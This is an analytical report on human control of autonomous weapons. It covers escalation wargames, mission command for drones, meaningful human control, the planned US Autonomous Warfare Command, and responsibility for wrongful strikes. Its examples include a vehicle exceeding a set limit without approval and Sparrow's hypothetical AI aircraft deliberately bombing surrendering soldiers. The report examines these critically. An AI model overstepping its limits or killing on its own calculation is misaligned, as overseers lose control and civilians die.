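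Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans write of "hyperwar" (CNAS, 2021). CNAS, a Washington research institute, is concerned that competition could push states to delegate decisions to machines even if they would rather not. People might then lose control over how a conflict escalates and have more difficulty ending it.

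The best-known test of these fears is a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The speed of the players' autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. This is risky because an opponent can't see a software setting and may not believe an announcement about it, yet the side that switched has given up some control. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. For example, a program may classify a warning shot as an attack that missed.

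The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese body that examined the same game, points out that machines would have to deter people and each other, and people would have to deter machines. States have little experience with any of this.

A wargame can show how escalation might happen, but it can't measure how likely it is. RAND described its own work as exploratory. The players were people imagining how autonomous systems would behave, and one game can't separate the effect of machine speed from the choices of that group. CNAS and CSIS later explained the danger more fully, but explaining how escalation could happen doesn't show how often it would.

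A mistaken shot also doesn't necessarily lead to war. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the United States and Iran did not fight a wider war over it. Their governments had days to consider a response. The danger is greatest when both the first shot and the response are automatic. A state could reduce this danger by letting machines intercept incoming weapons at full speed while requiring a person's approval for any counterattack. This would keep most mistaken shots from setting off an automatic exchange of attacks, but it would not help if the enemy mistook an interceptor for an attack.

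### Losing machines instead of people

Some strategists argue that uncrewed forces could calm a crisis, because losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at short notice and said the expected deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

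Kaushal and colleagues apply a similar idea to war itself, suggesting that in a limited war between sides with comparable machines, governments may be more willing to negotiate after losing many machines but before losing many people. They don't expect this in a total war, where states would probably fight on. They also consider fully matched forces unrealistic. A side that destroys its enemy's machines may then attack the people behind them, and a side that can't beat the machines may look for the operators, even in their living quarters.

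Lower pressure to retaliate can also encourage the other side to shoot first. If a government expects no serious response to shooting down a drone, it may shoot down more of them, and the drones' owner may send them where it would never risk a crew. This fits another RAND finding, that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

The calming effect applies only when a country's losses are machines. A drone's missile can still sink a crewed ship, and the sailors' families and government would want a response whether a person or a program chose the target.

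## How command changes: from giving orders to setting limits

When a machine acts too fast or too far away for anyone to direct it, its commander has to do most of the commanding before it leaves. Armed forces distinguish command from control. *Command* is the authority to decide what a force will do, together with responsibility for the result. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine that gives a commander responsibility, authority and accountability, and expects the commander to make decisions and lead. *Control* is the narrower work of directing some of a subordinate organisation's activities, such as how it implements an order.

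A ship's captain keeps command while someone else steers. A machine can likewise take over control, but it can't hold command, because it can't be responsible for anything.

| Model | Who holds command | Who or what exercises control |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal wingman | The mission commander, who usually delegates some authority to the pilot | The pilot assigns tasks, and software flies the aircraft |
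| Supervised partner, approval | The operator's superior, who delegates the authority to approve attacks | The operator decides on each attack, and the machine prepares it and carries it out |
| Supervised partner, veto | The superior who put the system in veto mode | The machine, unless the operator interrupts it |
| Full delegation | Whoever approved the mission's limits | The machine, within those limits |

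In October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A by sending it directives. Authority over a drone's weapons may belong to someone else in the formation, as it did when an operator aboard an E-7A approved an MQ-28's missile shot.

Supervision usually splits the job between an operator at a console and a superior elsewhere. This is dangerous if the superior doesn't know how the machine will respond to an order. By Hawley's account, that is how a routine order to get ready led a Patriot battery to shoot down an American F/A-18 in 2003.

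Under full delegation, command and control happen at different times. A commander might approve limits in the morning that a machine applies in the afternoon to a situation nobody had seen when the commander approved them.

### Mission command

Armies already have a way of commanding people they can't direct from moment to moment. Under *mission command*, the superior states the purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to act. Hepworth and colleagues trace the idea to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago. NATO has adopted it as its overall command philosophy, although Western forces differ a good deal in how they practise it.

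Mission command depends on the *commander's intent*, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. For example, a captain might order a lieutenant to hold a bridge so that ambulances can cross the river before dark. The lieutenant arrives to find that the bridge has collapsed, but there is a ford a kilometre upstream. Because the lieutenant knows the purpose of the order, they can move to the ford instead of guarding the collapsed bridge, even without radio contact.

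A commander who gives drones an area, a time limit and a type of target seems to be practising mission command. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a machine can be a subordinate in nearly this sense. They revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command an armed robot could meet.

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's intent | Depends on context | Yes |
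| Shared understanding | Depends on context | Yes, in the form of "functional confidence" |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Depends on context | Yes, within set bounds |
| Mission orders | Depends on context | Yes |

The four upgrades rest partly on advances in AI since 2020 and partly on a fictional scenario. In it, enemy fire wounds a soldier, and air defences rule out evacuation by air. The commander gives an uncrewed ground vehicle a spoken order to take the soldier to a field hospital, and the vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered track, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle more visible, it slows down, adding 2–3%, and reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour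 would add 7%, but the vehicle's message does not get through, and it takes the detour without approval. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is already partway round.

The story makes the proposal specific enough to criticise, but it can't show that a machine could do any of this, because the writers decided what their vehicle would understand.

### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

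#### Intent

The upgrade for intent is the best supported. Older software needed its goals as explicit quantities, while a language model can infer much of what follows from a spoken purpose. Even so, Hepworth and colleagues accept that a real system would need the intent, the constraints and the permitted actions in a form a machine can process. Researchers have proposed formal languages for this, including JSwarm, which borrows its structure from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language.

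Translating an order into instructions for a drone can leave out the order's purpose. "Stop the launchers from hitting the port" may become "attack anything in this area that matches the profile of a launcher". If a launcher's crew walked out with their hands up, a lieutenant who knew the purpose would see that there was no longer any reason to fire, but a drone that had only the translated order would attack.

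#### Shared understanding

Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes", but they also give the best argument against that answer. They observe that researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, mostly with questionnaires, and that nobody has measured, formalised or even defined the machine's side.

In the story, the vehicle gives a *back brief*, in which a subordinate repeats the mission, the plan and the main constraints. When the subordinate is a person, having to explain the plan in their own words exposes misunderstandings. A machine's back brief is weaker evidence of understanding, because the software that writes it may have little connection to the software that steers. Before launch, a unit could instead ask the machine what it would do in a dozen awkward cases, run those cases in a simulator and compare its answers with what it did.

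#### Trust

Both assessments rule out mutual trust. Soldiers act boldly on a commander's intent partly because they expect the commander to stand by them if a reasonable decision turns out badly, but a machine doesn't need that reassurance. Hepworth and colleagues think one-way trust may be enough for their evacuation if the vehicle is reliable and people still oversee it.

Soldiers may place the wrong kind of trust in the machine. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. Soldiers might conclude that it has bonded with the sergeant and treat it like the platoon's dog, when a quirk in its programming gives extra weight to a familiar beacon. Soldiers who believed it was loyal would expect it to stay with the sergeant under fire, but it might not be programmed to do so.

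#### Risk acceptance

A machine can estimate a risk, often better than a person can, but somebody still has to choose which risks are worth taking. The agreement that machines can accept risk therefore goes too far. If its confidence scores are accurate, a drone that attacks at 80% confidence or above may be wrong up to one time in five. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else is in the valley and how much damage the launchers are doing. In the evacuation story, the commander makes this choice by picking the route, so the vehicle only manages a risk that a person has accepted.

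#### Initiative

Disciplined initiative matters most for weapons. Hepworth and colleagues count the 7% detour as a success because the vehicle relaxed one of its limits to serve the commander's purpose. That is probably right for an ambulance, but an armed drone following the same logic might chase a launcher 7% beyond its boundary because the link was down and destroying launchers was its mission. The American directive would instead require the drone to break off or ask its operator.

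A weapon may therefore choose its route, switch sensors or give up an attack, but it must not extend the area, time or list of targets it has been given. A lieutenant gets more freedom because, unlike a weapon, a lieutenant can recognise a situation that nobody foresaw and answer for the decision afterwards.

### Meaningful human control

If a machine can't be a full subordinate, people need some other standard for how much of its behaviour has to remain theirs. The usual candidate is meaningful human control, under which people must keep enough understanding of and influence over a weapon to answer for its use. Definitions vary, and diplomats have been moving towards other wording. According to Hepworth and colleagues, reviews by Merel Ekelhof and Amanda Eklund found four common elements:

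- Operators have enough training and clear enough information to make sound decisions.
- Operators can intervene, and have enough time to do so.
- Designers have tested the system thoroughly enough that it behaves predictably and reliably.
- Someone is accountable at each stage, from design to retirement.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They adapted that theory into two conditions for machines.

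*Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A commander may have good reason to attack a launcher, but also reason to hold back if medics are treating someone beside it. A drone that can't detect medics does not track the second reason, however well it recognises launchers.

*Tracing* requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it is likely to have, and that others can rightly hold them responsible.

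Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. A person approved the shot that destroyed the British Tornado in 2003, yet the attack met both conditions poorly. The crew wanted to stop an Iraqi missile, but the computer's criteria were too broad to track that reason, and the crew's training had not prepared them well to understand the system. By contrast, an automatic defence on a ship might meet both conditions without anyone approving a shot, if the captain understood it well, had checked that no friendly aircraft were near, and switched it on only against missiles unlike anything else in the area.

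This is a better account of control than counting button presses, but it is hard to apply. The designer, the general and the local commander may have different reasons. The general may want above all to avoid civilian deaths, while the local commander wants the launcher gone by dusk. The two conditions do not by themselves determine whose reasons should prevail, and they set no threshold for how closely a system must track those reasons. The conditions would be easier to use for investigating why an attack went wrong than for certifying a weapon.

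### The case for meaningful human command

Kate Devitt introduced a rival standard, *meaningful human command*, in 2023. As Hepworth and colleagues summarise it, she wanted to keep people accountable without requiring them to intervene constantly. She based it on the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments to give or withhold if they later cannot speak for themselves. An "advance control directive" would set out the bounded actions an autonomous system may take in a range of scenarios.

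The comparison is a good one because both documents let someone make a decision in advance, when they can think about it properly. But a doctor reads the patient's directive and can recognise a case the patient never considered. The weapon would have to apply the directive to its own actions. The patient also accepts risks to their own body, whereas most of the risk in an attack falls on other people.

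Hepworth and colleagues use the same name for a somewhat different idea. They would have the machine act as a subordinate under mission command, instead of giving it a directive for each scenario. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system's actions with the ability to intervene, and argue that this defeats the purpose of building autonomous machines. Constant oversight needs a radio link that an enemy can attack, and it uses up the time that autonomy was supposed to save. Mission command also wouldn't need a new system of accountability for machines, because armed forces already assign responsibility through command.

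These points are strong objections to a rule that someone must always be watching, but much weaker objections to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, whose two conditions can be met without a communications link or a watching operator. Much of the dispute is therefore about a narrow definition of control.

The more serious objection is that command may weaken people's control over individual attacks. In the earlier example of six drones searching a valley for launchers, the commander's intent was clear and every drone stayed within its limits, yet about four of the six would attack timber lorries. Hepworth and colleagues want "meaningful" to refer to outcomes instead of individual actions. By that standard, the four attacks are a bad outcome, but the standard would not have required anyone to understand or be able to stop any of them.

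Under the proposal, the machine would work within certified bounds, its decisions would stay open to inspection, and a person would keep ultimate authority over the mission. These safeguards help before and after an attack but do little during one. In the evacuation story, the commander approves the detour only once it is under way. The commander could still have ordered the vehicle to turn back, but a missile strike can't be undone if the commander reviews it only after the missile has hit.

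Hepworth and colleagues also expect machines to divide their missions into parts and delegate these to other machines. Each robot would have something like a rank, showing what it is fit to do and where it belongs in the flow of information. This strengthens the objection, because if a lead drone assigns two others to "clear the northern road", those two are acting on one machine's interpretation of what a person wanted, and each further level of delegation adds another chance of error.

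Commanders will probably have to instruct large groups of machines by stating their intent, because they won't have time to instruct them any other way. They can still refuse to send armed machines where nobody can predict what the machines will treat as a target.

### Fixed points of intervention

Annett and Giordano, who work at the US National Defense University but write in a personal capacity, proposed in 2026 bringing people back into the process at chosen moments. They argue that delays and difficult choices used to force people to pause and reflect on military decisions, and that AI removes much of this friction. They see people's weakening engagement as a greater danger than autonomy itself.

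Annett and Giordano's April proposal, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), would deliberately restore some of the friction. They call for mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, outputs that people can inspect, and a log of decisions for later audit. Where machines carry out tasks under supervision, the proposal would require regular reviews instead of relying on passive monitoring.

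Checkpoints could make approval manageable for large groups. In the earlier example of 100 armed drones, an operator received 200 reports of possible targets an hour and could properly judge 30. If the software requested approval only for targets within 500 metres of a building, and these made up one report in ten, the operator could judge all 20 in 40 minutes. The other 180 attacks would go ahead under the preset limits. But if the software fails to detect a building, it won't request approval. Jamming also blocks approval at every checkpoint, as it does for any other approval request, so the attack stops there.

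By May the same two writers had changed their emphasis. *Synthesized Command & Control*, in Breaking Defense, argues that approving only the final strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person a narrow choice. It also argues that approving every step would be too slow. It proposes building the commander's intent into the software so that intent guides each decision.

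They express this with a formula borrowed from signal processing. A(*f*) is the machine's activity, sorted by how quickly each part of it changes. Slow parts include the commander's intent and standing policy, and fast parts are reactions to events. W(*f*) is a weight that the designers and commanders attach to each part, depending on the mission and its risks. Applying the weights gives the behaviour that people see:

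S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*)

For example, a drone's tendency to turn towards a new contact might have a strength of 10. Multiplied by a weight of 0.9 over open sea, this becomes 9, and multiplied by 0.2 near a town, it becomes 2, so the drone is less reactive where a hasty reaction would do more harm.

This might work well for manoeuvring, but it works badly for prohibitions. A low weight makes an attack outside the permitted area less likely but does not rule it out. To forbid such attacks, a commander needs a weight of exactly zero, which is an ordinary rule. Breaking Defense published the formula without any test of it. The criticism of last-minute approval is still sound, and it fits the evidence from Minab, where the important mistake was in the target file before anyone approved the strike. Combining the two proposals looks more promising than choosing between them. The software would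 contain hard limits and preferences, and there would be a few checkpoints where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

### Who may change the limits during a mission

Neither article specifies who may alter a machine's limits after it has left. In the valley example, a launcher might drive two kilometres past the boundary half an hour into the mission. The operator asks to extend the area, a change that takes a few seconds on a touchscreen. But the boundary marks the ground the commander checked for schools and hospitals, and nobody has checked the new strip.

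Only the person who approved a limit, or a superior or deputy who has the same information, should therefore be able to loosen it. But anyone should be able to tighten a limit without asking, just as anyone on a firing range can call a ceasefire. Someone who notices a bus entering the valley, for example, should be able to shrink the area or recall the drones. This will sometimes let a launcher escape, but that is usually a smaller loss than the deaths of the bus's passengers.

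Lost messages have the reverse effect. If two of the six drones miss an order to widen the area, they merely search less ground, but if they miss an order to shrink it, they may attack the bus. Each drone should acknowledge a change, and until it does, the commander has to assume it is still following the old limits.

A weapon that can loiter for nine hours may outlast the shift of the officer who launched it. The next officer then inherits limits that someone else chose for a situation that has since changed. Armies have rules for who takes over when a leader dies or goes off duty. An equivalent rule here would have the new officer either review and accept the limits or recall the weapon. A pilot who takes over another pilot's drones in mid-air needs the same information but has much less time to absorb it.

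Engineers can also change the limits without anyone issuing an order. A software update that lowers the confidence a drone needs before it attacks widens the permission the commander gave, even if the written instructions stay the same. The Air Force has already switched a YFQ-44A from one company's mission software to another's in flight. If the two programs respond differently to an order to close on a contact, the switch changes what the pilot's order means. Whoever approved the mission should have to approve such changes too.

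### Training people to set limits

A commander who sets limits has to predict how a machine will act within them, and that takes practice with the particular machine. Hepworth and colleagues call for realistic training in which commanders learn a system's limitations and how to communicate with it. They also call for designers to work closely with the units that will use the system. In a useful exercise, the commander would write down what the machines should do, let them run with the link cut, and compare the results with what was written. Wherever the machines stayed within the limits but did something the commander hadn't wanted, the limits were badly written. The unit would need to repeat the exercise after each major software update, because its experience with the old version might be misleading.

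Delegation could also weaken the skills it depends on. Officers learn to judge ground, timing and risk by making many small decisions early in their careers, and machines may take over those decisions. Twenty years later, the officers who approve limits might never have done the work they are delegating. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to assess how the use of AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills", according to Arms Control Today.

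### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters devoted to such weapons. It would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), he also announced new job specialties in each military department for people who work with autonomous systems. The command would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). It does not exist yet, despite the wording of some headlines.

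The plan grew quickly during the year. In April, Hegseth told a House committee to expect a sub-unified command, a smaller body that an existing combatant commander can set up with the secretary's approval (DefenseScoop, 2026). The same month, U.S. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, created a separate body with nearly the same name (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with a bill that would permit a full combatant command under a four-star general, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). A committee staffer told reporters that Ukraine's separate drone service was part of the inspiration (Defense One, 2026). The staffer expected the new command to eventually hand the job of preparing uncrewed forces over to the existing services.

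Creating a combatant command requires legislation. The annual defence bill was not yet law when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December 2026. The start-up funding is also uncertain because it is supposed to come from a separate budget bill, whose passage was in doubt in late October (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

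The team setting up the command, called Project Agincourt, issued a memo on 30 November with the following deadlines, as Vincent reported.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the powers the command would need |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a choice of commander |
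| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act. The work might then start on time, but with a narrower legal basis than the plan calls for.

The command's approved mission is mostly to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and adapt them in use. It does not specify who will set the limits on an armed drone. If the new command supplies the drones and their software while a regional commander uses them, the people who best understand the machines will work in a different headquarters from the people who approve the attacks. Tracing would then be difficult, because it requires one person with enough understanding to answer for the result. Each service is also due to set up a component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of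 Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Those components could reduce this separation by posting people who know the software to the headquarters that approve missions.

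## Who answers for a wrongful attack

How an army divides an attack between people and machines also determines what evidence is left after a mistake and whose decisions that evidence concerns. An invented case illustrates the differences.

### One lorry, four arrangements

An army is hunting missile launchers in a valley. At dusk, a long flatbed lorry carries eleven farm workers under a tarpaulin along the valley road, away from the fighting. Software on a drone labels the lorry a launcher with 87% confidence, and the drone's missile kills everyone on board. Twenty-five minutes earlier, a liaison officer told headquarters that civilians were leaving the valley by lorry, but a clerk filed the message and nobody passed it on.

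If the drone is a loyal wingman, a fighter pilot 40 kilometres behind it looks at a small picture for four seconds and orders the attack. If a person must approve each attack, a reviewer at headquarters studies a larger picture for 40 seconds and clicks "accept" for the 22nd time that hour. If a person can only veto attacks, the software gives the operator 30 seconds' notice that it will fire, but the operator is examining another alert and does not respond in time. Under full delegation, a commander has given the drone 40 minutes to attack any launcher in the valley that it identifies with at least 80% confidence. The liaison officer's message arrives five minutes after launch, and the enemy is jamming the recall signal.

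| Arrangement | Who chose the lorry | Who could have stopped the attack | What that person knew | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal wingman | The pilot, from the drone's detection | The pilot | The label, the confidence figure and a small picture | The order, the radio traffic and the drone's sensor data |
| Supervised partner, approval | The software proposed it and the reviewer accepted | The reviewer | The same label and a better picture | The picture and the time of the click |
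| Supervised partner, veto | The software | The operator, for thirty seconds | Almost nothing about this lorry | An entry showing that nobody objected |
| Full delegation | The software | Nobody after launch | The commander knew the limits and perhaps the test results, but never saw the lorry | The mission order and whatever data the drone brings home |

The veto entry would look the same if the operator had studied the lorry for the full thirty seconds and agreed with the label. In every version, the person who could have stopped the attack didn't have the information at headquarters that could have saved the farm workers. The reviewer came closest to having it, since the message was in the same building, but nothing on the screen indicated a need to look for it.

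### What a criminal court would have to prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Its general rule requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or have been aware that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. An honest mistake of fact is a defense if it means the accused lacked this intent. The pilot and the reviewer both believed they were attacking a launcher, so neither committed this crime.

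Some courts accept recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. In 2009 an ICC chamber read the Rome Statute as requiring more. Even under the recklessness standard, a prosecutor would need evidence that the reviewer noticed something like legs under the tarpaulin, suspected they belonged to civilians and approved the attack anyway. The ICC can't punish a reviewer who was careless and looked too briefly, but national military law can, for example as dereliction of duty.

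The veto operator is even harder to convict. A prosecutor would have to show that the operator knew about the lorry, had a duty to intervene and chose not to, but the operator was busy with another alert.

Full delegation may not protect the people involved from liability, even though nobody saw the lorry. A commander who sends out many drones may know more about the likely result than any reviewer does. In the earlier example of a valley with 200 timber lorries, the software mistook 2% of lorries for launchers, so the chance that it would mark at least one was about 98%. A commander who had read those test results would have known that a wrongful attack was almost certain, without knowing which lorry the drones would hit. A prosecutor could argue that this amounts to awareness of what will happen in the ordinary course of events. The argument is strained, because courts usually ask what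 the accused knew about a particular attack, but it is stronger than any against the reviewer.

A commander who never opened the test report has a better defence than one who read it carefully, which gives commanders a reason not to read it. Armies could remove this incentive by making it an offence to approve a mission without reading the report.

### Why a machine is not a subordinate in law

A second basis for criminal responsibility is the commander's failure to control others. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if three conditions are met. The crimes must have resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. The commander must have known, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing crimes or were about to. The commander must also have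 failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, stop them or refer them to the authorities.

Under Article 28, prosecutors can show that a commander "should have known" of a crime, which is much easier than proving intent, but somebody else must have committed that crime. A drone can't commit one, because it has no intent, and the ICC tries only human beings. Nor could a commander refer the drone to the authorities for trial. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to treat machines as subordinates under mission command, but that would not make the machines subordinates under Article 28. Legally, the drone is a weapon and the commander who sent it is its user, so prosecutors would again have to prove intent.

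The other three arrangements do include human subordinates. If the reviewer had deliberately approved an attack on civilians, a superior who ignored warnings about that reviewer could be guilty under Article 28. In the lorry case the reviewer made an honest mistake, so the superior had no crime to prevent.

Armed forces often say that the commander remains responsible whatever the software does. That may be true within the chain of command, where a superior can relieve an officer without proving a crime. But *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* warns that command responsibility is hard to exercise meaningfully when systems produce targets faster than people can review them thoroughly. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes a commander who must answer for AI-derived recommendations they cannot fully audit, "on a clock that closes in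 ninety seconds".

### State responsibility

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whether or not any soldier committed a crime. It couldn't blame the drone, since its own soldiers launched it. A claimant would have to prove that the attack broke a rule, but not what was in the pilot's mind. The most useful rule here requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

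The filed message is strong evidence for this claim. No individual both knew about the evacuation and could stop the attack, but the army as a whole had the information and the time to use it. The state would probably reply that a reasonable commander could have made the same mistake. Courts and investigators judge such mistakes by what was known or available at the time, and the Lieber Institute's *Designing for Reasonableness* argues that decision-support software significantly changes what counts as reasonable. Relying on a label that has been right a hundred times may look sensible, but it may not if checking the message log first would have taken ten seconds.

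The main difficulty with this route is finding a court. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and the farm workers' families could rarely sue a foreign state in their own country, because states are generally immune from one another's courts. Compensation therefore often depends on diplomacy. In 1996 the United States agreed, without accepting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed aboard the airliner that the Vincennes had shot down eight years earlier.

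### Suing the company that made the software

The developer may also have made a mistake, perhaps by training the software on too few pictures of flatbed lorries with tarpaulins. The families would have to prove that the product was defective, that the defect caused the deaths and that the law lets them sue.

In the United States, a very similar claim failed at that last step. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the American government and companies that had helped to build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, reasoning that neither the government nor the weapons' makers owe the ordinary duty of care in combat. Military contractors have a further defence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1988. A contractor is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of any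 dangers it knew about.

The government contractor defence is harder to apply to software that learns from examples than to a helicopter door. If the government specified only that the program should find 90% of launchers and left the developer to choose the training pictures, the specification may not have been precise enough to protect the developer. The developer needs this defence only if the court doesn't dismiss the case because the deaths happened in combat.

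Developers and armed forces can also blame each other. According to *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, engineers regularly say that they only build a technology and others choose how to use it, while users say that they only use it as its makers intended. After the strike on the school at Minab, Palantir likewise said it was not responsible for the data in its system. An army can write error limits and penalties into its contract, but the developer would pay those penalties to the army, not to the victims' families.

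### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Someone may be to blame for the lorry even if the law punishes no one. A *responsibility gap* is a case in which a machine causes wrongful harm and no person can fairly be held responsible, even morally. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that autonomous weapons would create one.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft flown by advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so deliberately, with full knowledge of the situation, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument then runs as follows:

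1. Fighting a war justly requires that it be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent.
3. Once the machine is autonomous enough, the commanding officer can't fairly be held responsible either.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. Using such weapons in war is therefore unethical.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people when nobody can answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. He allows for occasional accidents but objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to identify a responsible person.

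He gives two reasons for the second premise. The programmers may have told the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

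The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, and that the same is true of a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But armies buy autonomous weapons because they expect them to choose targets well, and he thinks a machine that really chooses is different from an inaccurate shell. The officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it. At some point, blaming the officer means punishing someone for an action they did not control.

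To support the fourth premise, Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering that would move people to sympathy or remorse. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and its owners would have to care about losing it as they care about losing soldiers, which would defeat one purpose of building it. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will be too independent for their commanders to answer for them but still too limited to answer for themselves. He compares them to child soldiers, who make real choices in battle but can't bear full responsibility for them.

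The software in the lorry case wrongly matched a shape to a pattern, rather than weighing up the lives of eleven farm workers and deciding to end them. This makes the case much closer to the stray shell than to Sparrow's. Sparrow wrote that the weapons of his day remained comparable to other long-range weapons, so his argument is mainly about machines with goals and reasons of their own. He thought that requiring human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but added that a related problem arises when a pilot has to rely on an AI system's label to decide what to attack. The wingman and approval versions of the lorry case fit that description well.

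### Whether the gap can be closed

*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2022) maps the many proposals philosophers have made for closing the gap. One is that commanders are responsible for deploying something they can't predict. Someone who lets an unfamiliar dog loose in a playground can't excuse the bites by saying that the dog chose whom to bite. The commander may not control what the drone does after launch, but does control whether to launch it. This argument is persuasive when the commander knew the risk or could easily have found out. It makes the commander answerable for taking an unreasonable risk, though not for every death as if they had ordered it. If thorough tests had found one error in ten thousand and the drone still hit the lorry, the commander might be blameless, as a careful artillery officer sometimes is.

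*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that Sparrow's argument requires a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them, and that this combination is incoherent. If so, every decision belongs to a person. Sparrow's best answer is the example of child soldiers, who seem to combine real choice with reduced responsibility. But child soldiers have minds, and the main disagreement is over whether a machine without one could combine the two in the same way.

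Another reply, found in HCSS's *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), spreads the responsibility among several people. In the lorry case, a designer used too few pictures of lorries, an official bought the software without asking about false alarms, a commander set the threshold at 80%, and a clerk filed a message that should have gone to the operations room. Together, these mistakes explain the deaths better than any one of them does, but each person's share may be too small to justify a penalty. Some philosophers therefore suggest that a senior person should agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. That gives the families someone to face, but it doesn't make that person guilty, and Sparrow's first premise requires someone who can *justly* be held responsible.

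A third group of critics denies that the accountability gap is any wider for autonomous weapons than for other weapons. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people after its crew mistook the building for one the Taliban had seized. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. The criminal law had nobody to convict even though people had chosen and attacked the target. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes this kind of comparison between human mistakes and mistakes involving autonomous weapons, according to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), which replies to him. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly calls much of the ethical anxiety about military AI misplaced, since artillery and strategic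 bombing had already put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it.

The comparison is right about criminal law, but it overlooks that investigators could ask the crew after Kunduz what they had seen and why they believed it. Comparing machines with error-prone people also ignores that the two produce the result together, as Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues. A reviewer who accepts a false label makes a human mistake that the machine has made more likely.

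Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to show both that they exist and that they matter. Today's weapons probably don't create gaps in Sparrow's strict sense, since somebody nearly always chose to deploy the weapon and could have learned more about it. It is easier to show that gaps matter. If an army can attack a hundred targets a day with software that nobody can fairly be punished for trusting, it has less reason to fix the software.

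### The moral crumple zone

Sparrow worries that no one can fairly be blamed. For *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents with automated systems, along with the press coverage, and found that responsibility could wrongly fall on a human who had little control over what the system did. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

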